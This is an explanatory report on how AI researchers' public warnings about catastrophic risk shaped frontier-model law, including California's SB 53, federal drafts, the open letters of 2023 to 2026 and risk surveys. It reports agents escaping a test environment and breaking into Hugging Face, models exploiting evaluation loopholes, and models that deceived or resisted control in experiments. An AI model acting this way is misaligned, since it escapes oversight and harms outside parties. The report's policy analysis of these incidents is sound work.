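# How public warnings by AI researchers about catastrophic risk become legal standards for frontier models

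## Frontier models, catastrophic risk and the kinds of legal rule

Frontier AI law is the set of duties that governments place on companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of it began as warnings from researchers, which lawmakers then changed considerably. In May 2023, AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement about the "risk of extinction from AI", which appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Two years later, California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first US state law written for frontier models. The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, uses a casualty threshold that a court can apply instead of extinction. Under the act, a catastrophic risk starts at the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people". The signatories wanted to "open up discussion",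 according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), whereas a statute has to be clear enough for a company to know what it must do and for a judge to decide whether it complied.

### How developers build and test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many tasks, such as writing text, producing computer code and answering scientific questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, describes how developers make such a model in stages. They first collect and clean a large body of data. The model itself is a network of simple units whose connections carry adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, it processes billions or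 trillions of examples, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want. Finally, they combine the model with filters, tools and an interface to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around the model GPT-5. A system that has a web browser, a memory and some freedom to plan its own steps is an agent.

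"Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so US state laws use the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Computation is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is the total above which a legal duty applies. California's is 10^26 operations, and it counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Training computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

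The stages also affect when a duty begins. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new model when it releases the model to outsiders, but giving the model to an outside tester does not count as release. A separate duty covers use inside the company, because a model can do damage before any customer uses it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give an AI agent software that contains security flaws and count how many it finds. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an agent found 77% of the flaws. A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. Developers and regulators therefore cannot reliably predict from results before release what a model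 will do afterwards, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call an evaluation gap.

Tests can also cause the harm they are meant to measure. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes how agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a security test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with its models. Developers have an ordinary reason to do this, because testers learn little about whether a model can perform a dangerous task if it refuses to try, but the test environment must then be secure enough to contain the model.

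### Catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Fifty-one deaths can meet the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, while extinction would mean more than eight billion. The act also requires a single incident, so a slow surrender of human control, spread over many companies and years, could be an existential risk without counting as a catastrophic risk under the act.

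The EU AI Act uses a third term, "systemic risk", for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use the same term for the effects of AI's spread through society, such as lost jobs, and warn readers that the two meanings differ.

Frontier models can contribute to large harms through misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a person intends the harm and uses the model to help cause it, for instance by building a biological weapon. Safeguards against misuse include refusals, filters and checks on who is using the model. In loss of control, an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user, and they cannot readily stop it. This can happen without a malicious user, so filtering users' requests does little to prevent it. Containment, monitoring and a working means of shutdown matter more.

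Some writers use "loss of control" only for the extreme case. Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios with no clear path to regaining control. From evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for such scenarios. The Hugging Face attack does not overturn that judgement, because the attack ended. But it lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI says it learned of it from the victim, according to the California Attorney General's complaint.

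There is already a legal dispute over how to describe such an event. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and took it as evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. Attorney General Rob Bonta rejects the idea that the machines went rogue and blames OpenAI for choosing to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. Both descriptions can be true, but Bonta's could bring the case under laws that existed long before frontier models.

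Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. California's definition of catastrophic risk takes this into account by excluding information that anyone can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, so a model creates no catastrophic risk under the act by repeating a published textbook.

### The five parts of a legal standard

Turning a warning into a legal standard requires deciding who is covered, what harm counts, what those covered must do, who checks that they do it, and what happens if they don't. The table compares SB 53 with a June 2026 federal discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Its account of the draft comes from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

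| Part | California's SB 53 | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above a compute threshold; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| What harm counts | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a listed kind of incident | The same figures and a similar list |
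| What they must do | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report critical safety incidents | Publish a safety framework; disclose risks assessed, results and steps taken before release |
| Who checks | A state office reviews incident reports; no compulsory audit | Licensed independent auditors, every six months |
| What follows a breach | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

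A safety framework is a developer's written policy for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. A critical safety incident is an event that California requires a developer to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. In a third-party audit, an independent body checks whether a developer does what the law or its own framework requires. California calls a company above the revenue threshold a "large frontier developer".

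The two texts are nearly identical on coverage and harm but differ greatly on checking and punishment. A single thirty-day violation would cost at most $1 million in California and up to $30 million under the draft. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

A legal rule can also lack one of its parts, such as a penalty. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its civil penalty applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident violates the act but faces no fine under that clause.

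Other laws may fill the gap. The caption of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, cited California's general statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 leaves such laws in place because its duties add to those a company already has.

### Numbers, open words and permission

Lawmakers can write each part as a precise rule or as an open standard. The $500 million line is a precise rule, because a company can tell from its accounts whether it has crossed it. Words such as "reasonable" and "material" are open standards, whose meaning stays uncertain until a regulator or a court applies them to a case. SB 53 mixes the two even within one definition, where a risk must be "foreseeable and material" and also reach the casualty or damage figure.

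Numerical thresholds are easy to apply but go out of date, so from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of who and what SB 53 covers. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that it falls under them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Only the Legislature can then change the figures, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An open standard needs updating less often, but it leaves a careful company unsure how much it must do to comply. New York's legislature used an open standard in the RAISE bill it sent to the governor in 2025, which would have forbidden the release of a model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

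SB 53 leaves an unusual amount of the rule to the companies. The act sets no test score that a model must pass. A large frontier developer defines its own danger thresholds in its framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to follow them. This uses the knowledge of the people closest to the models, but a loosely written framework constrains its developer less. In November 2026 a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set the baseline instead, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

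A company under a disclosure duty may release its model once it has published what the law requires, whereas a company under an approval duty must wait for permission. SB 53 imposes disclosure duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's method as trusting companies to manage the risk while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. The paper defends this method as a response to the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until harm may already have occurred, because disclosure produces evidence for later laws. This defence is fair as long as any harm in the meantime is small enough that lawmakers can still learn from it.

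As of early December 2026, no US law requires a general government licence for frontier models. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a system of clearance before release, which the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared to the review of new drugs (National Law Review, *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*). A power to stop a model is less restrictive than a licence because the company may proceed until the government acts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill under which only the Department of Commerce could seek a halt, and a federal judge would have to agree (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Newsom's panel would go further and let state officials order an emergency shutdown themselves (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

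### The instruments

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes without legal compulsion. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntarily. Breaking such a promise is not in itself an offence, but it can become one indirectly. California, for example, accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about how safely it tested its models, which makes the company's public assurances evidence against it.

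An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to their agencies. It is quick to issue, but a successor can withdraw it, and it cannot create duties for companies that no statute authorises. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, a fellow Republican, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By May 2026 the Commerce Department's review of state laws and related work at two other agencies had stalled.

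A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it binds companies whether they agree or not. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new duties, gives start dates of January 2026 for California, January 2027 for New York and 2028 for the yearly audits in Illinois.

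A federal statute can override state law, which Trump's order could not do. This is called pre-emption. The June 2026 draft would have set aside, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk is the FRONTIER Act, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) summarises its duties. Trahan has since been reworking that bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to press reports cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This approach, called "floor" pre-emption, would leave stricter state laws in force.

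Statutes tend to contain little technical detail, so codes of practice and technical standards supply it. A code of practice sets out detailed measures for meeting a broader legal duty. Under the EU AI Act, a developer may sign such a code to help show that it complies, but it must meet the underlying duty whether or not it signs. A technical standard is a specification from a standards body, for example on how to manage risk or secure a computer system. It binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it. SB 53 refers to national and international standards but doesn't require a large frontier developer to adopt any particular one, only to describe how it incorporates them into its framework.

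### Milestones, 2023 to December 2026

- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the one-sentence statement on extinction.
- November 2023: Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain commission an international scientific report on AI safety.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a stricter California bill with compulsory audits and a shutdown requirement.
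- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Trump orders federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.
- July 2026: Agents running on OpenAI models attack Hugging Face.
- 23 July 2026: The FRONTIER Act enters the US House; by early December Congress has not passed it.
- 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.
- 18 November 2026: Newsom publishes his panel's proposals for state safety standards, compulsory independent testing and emergency shutdowns.

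## What the researchers' warnings claim and ask for

Between March 2023 and October 2026, AI researchers issued several public warnings about advanced AI. Many people signed more than one, and the fears in them overlap, but the requests differ greatly. Some signatories named only an aim, such as making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction. Others wanted a pause or a prohibition, and a few proposed specific duties, such as reporting security failures to a registry. Someone drafting a law can copy a specific duty almost directly but has to make nearly every decision themselves when given only an aim.

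### The pause letter and the extinction statement, 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, and it has 31,810 signatures. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the institute, a non-profit, according to Fortune (2023). Its staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, his colleague Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

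The signatories warned that companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. They feared propaganda, the loss of jobs and, at the extreme, the loss of control over civilisation. Their evidence was a list of twelve works on the risks, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to a paper on the dangers of large language models, and two papers on the abilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Much of this evidence was argument about systems that did not yet exist.

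The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asks all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If the companies will not, it says, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit them. The letter also lists measures that are much closer to legislation: a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes.

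The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4." The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) calls the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power and suggests that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it gives no number. California's compute threshold uses the same proxy. The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent for pausing. Scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA over safety concerns, and the conference set rules for resuming them. The comparison is limited because those scientists were not competing to sell a product.

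The letter's text leaked early, some people maliciously added false signatures, and some genuine signatories qualified their support. The institute replied that signatories need not agree with the letter "a hundred percent". That is reasonable, but a long letter with many demands gives each signatory many points they might disagree with.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, asked people to sign its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by its release on 30 May 2023. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

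Because the text is so short, people who disagree about much else could sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, although they compete with each other, but Meta's leaders did not. Other signatories included professors from Chinese universities, a Russian researcher, the climate writer Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. Signatories could disagree about whether the main danger was engineered viruses or AI escaping human control, how soon it might come, and what, if anything, to do about it. The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge", so that experts who worried in private would learn that others worried too, and that everyone now knew it.

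The sentence achieved this breadth by leaving out specifics. The Irish Times' *Mitigating risk of 'extinction' from AI technology should be 'global priority'* (2023) pointed out that it does not specify what might become extinct. It also gives no mechanism, date or evidence, and does not assign anyone a task. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, signed it and could then have voted for or against almost any AI bill without contradicting himself.

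### Research budgets, red lines and a ban, 2024 to 2025

In May 2024 Bengio, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They argued that companies were racing to build systems that pursue goals on their own, that nobody knew how to make such systems reliably safe, and that the outcome could include large-scale loss of life or human extinction. As part of their evidence, they estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety.

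Their requests were the most detailed up to that point. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They asked governments to require incident reports and the registration of frontier systems, protect whistleblowers, and give auditors access to models. They also wanted developers to carry the burden of showing that their plans keep risks at an acceptable level. A drafter could turn several of these requests into legal clauses. California's SB 53, a year later, requires incident reports but doesn't require audits or address how companies divide their budgets.

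The two big campaigns of 2025 called for bans. On 22 September, as the UN General Assembly met, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI developer or user may do. More than 200 people had signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The number of signatories later passed 300. Several are legislators, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety legislation, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU AI Act through the European Parliament.

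The organisers had better evidence than the pause letter's writers, because they could draw on two more years of testing. They cited experiments in which models behaved deceptively or resisted control. They also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI themselves rated their newest models' risk of biological misuse as medium to high.

The campaign does not formally endorse any particular red line, but its examples include bans on systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them, and on systems that copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation. Diplomats and scientists would settle the definitions. The organisers suggest enforcing the red lines through a treaty, national laws with licences, audits and penalties, and an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. They report six workshops and contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries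 since the launch, but no agreement.

A month after the red-lines launch, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want a ban on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This statement, too, was meant to attract a broad range of signatories. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon alongside Hinton. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

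This request is much firmer than the 2023 statement's, because a company that trained a superintelligent model would plainly breach it. But a statute would need a test for superintelligence that works before anyone has built one, and someone with the authority to declare that scientists agree and the public consents. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have tried to fill such gaps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while keeping current, safe applications available.

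### Warnings from inside the companies, July to September 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in his blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi). A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. The total soon reached 1,324, according to the programmer Willison. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. By one count in Mowshowitz's post, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, against about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind.

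The employees' claim was narrower than a warning of extinction. They wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing down together. The letter contains no data. Its evidence is the signers' position as employees who see models before the public does.

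The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking it to prepare for a slowdown, but were careful not to ask for one yet. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) after talking to many of them.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through the letter clause by clause and found it too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed this widely about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would not open a joint statement by praising better commutes. He also disliked the phrase "address emerging risks", because a reader may take it to mean today's security lapses when a signatory means the replacement of humanity. He would have written that society may need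 the option to stop. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right, since many people would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop". The 2023 statement had also accepted ambiguous wording to get more signatures. A legal drafter, though, needs to know which risk the tools are for, because monitoring a company's security and halting research across several countries require very different powers.

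In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. He wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and still worked there, confirmed that colleagues believe this and put his own estimate of the risk above 10% within a decade. These remarks are testimony from two people at one company about what colleagues believe, and they describe a danger without proposing a rule.

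Both men had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier. A joint text can therefore be much milder than the views of the people who sign it. Others at the same companies were less alarmed. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, wrote when he signed that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary.

Later that month Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped write a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed it up again. The employees had described the same danger in July, in a letter that only company staff could sign. In the paper, leading academics joined them in warning about it.

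### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, made the most practical request of the series. They wanted an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of significant security incidents. Containment means keeping a model inside its developer's test environment. The scientists asked developers and testers to adopt strict standards immediately and to keep frontier models "air-gapped" at first, with no connection to outside networks, CNA reported.

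The signatories based their warning on a series of real events, starting with the attack on Hugging Face. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said the group wrote it because models were breaking containment during testing (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The signatories expect later incidents to do far more damage, including to critical infrastructure, if nothing changes. Under their proposal, developers would report every incident involving a containment failure, and the international regulator would eventually publish the reports.

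The case for these duties does not depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and sees the incidents mainly as engineering failures. Containment standards exist to prevent such failures, so a legislator who agrees with LeCun could still vote for the standards.

Others had made similarly concrete proposals over the summer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body for AI risks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). MeriTalk reported that on 30 July a coalition of research and safety groups asked the Trump administration to investigate the Hugging Face breach with independent auditors. Investigating one event requires less new law than creating a permanent duty, and the findings could show which duty would have helped.

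### How the requests changed

| Warning | Main request | Type | Left for the drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models above GPT-4 for six months | Pause, plus a list of duties | The threshold; how to verify the pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk a global priority | Aim | Everything |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Incident reports, registration, audits, a third of research budgets | Specific duties | Thresholds and penalties |
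| Red lines, September 2025 | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | Prohibition | Which acts to ban |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | No development without scientific consensus and public support | Prohibition | A test for superintelligence; who judges consensus |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Build tools for a coordinated slowdown | Preparation for a pause | The tools; when to use them |
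| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Containment standards, an incident registry, isolation from networks | Specific duties | Which models; which incidents; penalties |

Demands for a pause weakened between 2023 and 2026. The pause letter's signatories wanted training to stop immediately, while the company employees wanted the ability to slow it later. The employees had a reason to prefer this, since a pause would have stopped their own work.

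The pause letter already listed specific duties, such as audits and liability. By October 2026, scientists could also base a duty on an actual event: OpenAI's agents had reached the open internet from a test environment, so the scientists asked for tests with no outside connection. They asked for models to be air-gapped "initially", so the drafter of a statute would still have to decide when that period ends and what happens to a company that ends it early.

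The number of signatures on a statement is a poor guide to how much weight it deserves. Anyone could sign the superintelligence statement online, so its 134,015 signatures are evidence of public support. The 1,324 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier", which was open only to employees of AI companies, are evidence of what people close to the technology expect.

### Who warns, and what they stand to gain

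Academics usually have no model to sell, but they compete for research money. Both the pause letter and the *Science* paper asked for more spending on safety research, some of which would go to people who signed. Some researchers also work for or advise AI companies. Dawn Song signed the extinction statement as a professor at Berkeley and "Pacing the Frontier" as a vice-president at Meta. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, advises Elon Musk's company xAI.

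Employees know more about unreleased models, but their income depends on the companies that build them. Some evidently thought speaking openly was risky. Although OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", 267 of its first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous.

A researcher who resigns to give a warning gives up a job, which makes their sincerity easier to believe. The warning can still be wrong, and a former employee's inside knowledge goes out of date. Some also build a new career on the subject. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI.

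Many people find it odd that chief executives warn of a disaster while continuing to build AI, since they have the most to gain from selling it and the most power to slow it down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes one explanation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather that everyone held back than that everyone raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. A sincere executive in that position would keep building and ask the government to restrain all companies at once. Because an insincere executive could do the same, continued building doesn't show whether a warning is sincere.

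### Marketing, rivals and the replies

Critics suspect that warnings from companies are a form of advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and investors and customers like powerful products. The Future of Life Institute was accused of fuelling hype within days of its 2023 letter. It defended its claim by saying that many leading scientists thought human-level AI achievable, that companies openly pursued it, and that the consequences would be profound if they were right. It also admitted that it might be wrong. The institute had little to advertise, since it is a non-profit and was asking companies to stop training.

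In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI and urged the industry to take "meaningfully different actions". Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who noticed that Wang did not offer to slow Meta down or ask the government to intervene. This objection is strong because anyone can check what Wang asked for without guessing at his motives. Fithian wanted an immediate halt to the training of new frontier models and a deal with China, and he thought the industry had too much influence over the terms of the debate.

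By that measure, some company warnings do better. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face attack had forced his company to pause its own training, which set back its work. Anthropic's draft federal bill could restrict Anthropic too, since it would allow a court to halt a model, including one of the company's own. "Pacing the Frontier" falls in between, since it commits no company to anything today but asks for tools that could later restrain all of them.

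The other charge is that companies want rules that shut out rivals. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Compliance costs are harder for a small company to bear, and a strict rule on releasing models could stop developers from publishing model weights for anyone to download.

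The dispute returned in July 2026, when Nvidia and other large firms urged US policymakers not to ban open models. Willison quotes a statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The same statement called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's model. This might keep dangerous abilities from spreading, and it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. A legislator who knew Anthropic's motive would still not know which effect is larger.

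The laws so far give the charge only limited support. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for large developers, so a start-up escapes most of them. The scientists' October 2026 letter could be harder on open developers, because nobody can air-gap a model once its weights are public. But that request came from scientists in 34 countries, most of whom are unlikely to be trying to protect the large AI companies.

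A speaker's motives matter most when their word is the only evidence. When employees write that their companies may be close to automating AI research, outsiders have to decide how far to trust them. The attack on Hugging Face is different because the victim, a company outside OpenAI, has its own account of what happened.

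## Estimates of the probability of catastrophe and their use in lawmaking

Some people who warn about AI estimate the probability of catastrophe. Hubinger, for example, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Insiders call such an estimate "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Researchers collect these estimates by surveying AI scientists or questioning experienced forecasters, and some insiders announce their own. All of these estimates are judgements, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to count. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can check a 10% chance of rain against thousands of similar days.

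### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the best-known survey four times. It had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) covers the 2023 round, which drew responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. The researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

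Each respondent saw one of three versions of that question, chosen at random. One had no deadline, one covered the next 100 years, and one covered only catastrophes that follow from people's inability to control advanced AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 10% for the version about loss of control and 5% for the other two. This is odd, because a catastrophe with one particular cause cannot be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version, but naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

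The fourth round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (a response rate of 10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. On the version of the question without a deadline, the median estimate was now 10% and the mean 18.3%.

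The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two points, which suggests a smaller change of opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents change their answers. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If that share had been 49%, the median would have been lower, perhaps by half.

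When the same researchers were asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety. A legislator who accepted the 10% estimate would therefore have most respondents' support for funding that research, but much less support for slowing AI down.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers named, in their own words, the one thing about AI that most worried them. Only 3% named existential risk, a finding *Nature* reported in April 2026. This is compatible with the estimates above, because people can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something they expect to happen next year. The answers are therefore good evidence of researchers' priorities, but only weak evidence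 of how likely they think extinction is. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey ranked their worries in a similar order, with 83% substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps. One sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that may escape control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such arguments. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out.

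*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives some support to the first explanation. Kestin and Soares polled 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares, who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome of superhuman AI, argued for this view and answered objections. The median estimate moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come, and some may have felt pressure to agree, so the levels of their estimates are poor evidence of what the wider public believes. Even so, an estimate is a weak basis for a law if an hour's discussion can move it by a whole band.

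### Forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on existential risks, in which 169 participants had time to research questions, write down their reasons and argue with each other. About half were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions about politics and economics, and the rest were mostly specialists in particular risks. After months of discussion, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. Leaving out a few participants who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

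The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, a threshold far short of extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives two sets of answers, one for slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant, and one for rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The experts' estimate for 2100 was five times higher under rapid progress. Anyone quoting one of these figures to a legislature therefore has to say which rate of progress it assumes.

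The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller event that caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought such an event more likely than not by 2050, and the superforecaster put the chance at 70%. Panelists most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The two groups had disagreed widely about extinction in 2022, so the smaller harm is easier to agree about. Its casualty figure is also close to the one in California's law.

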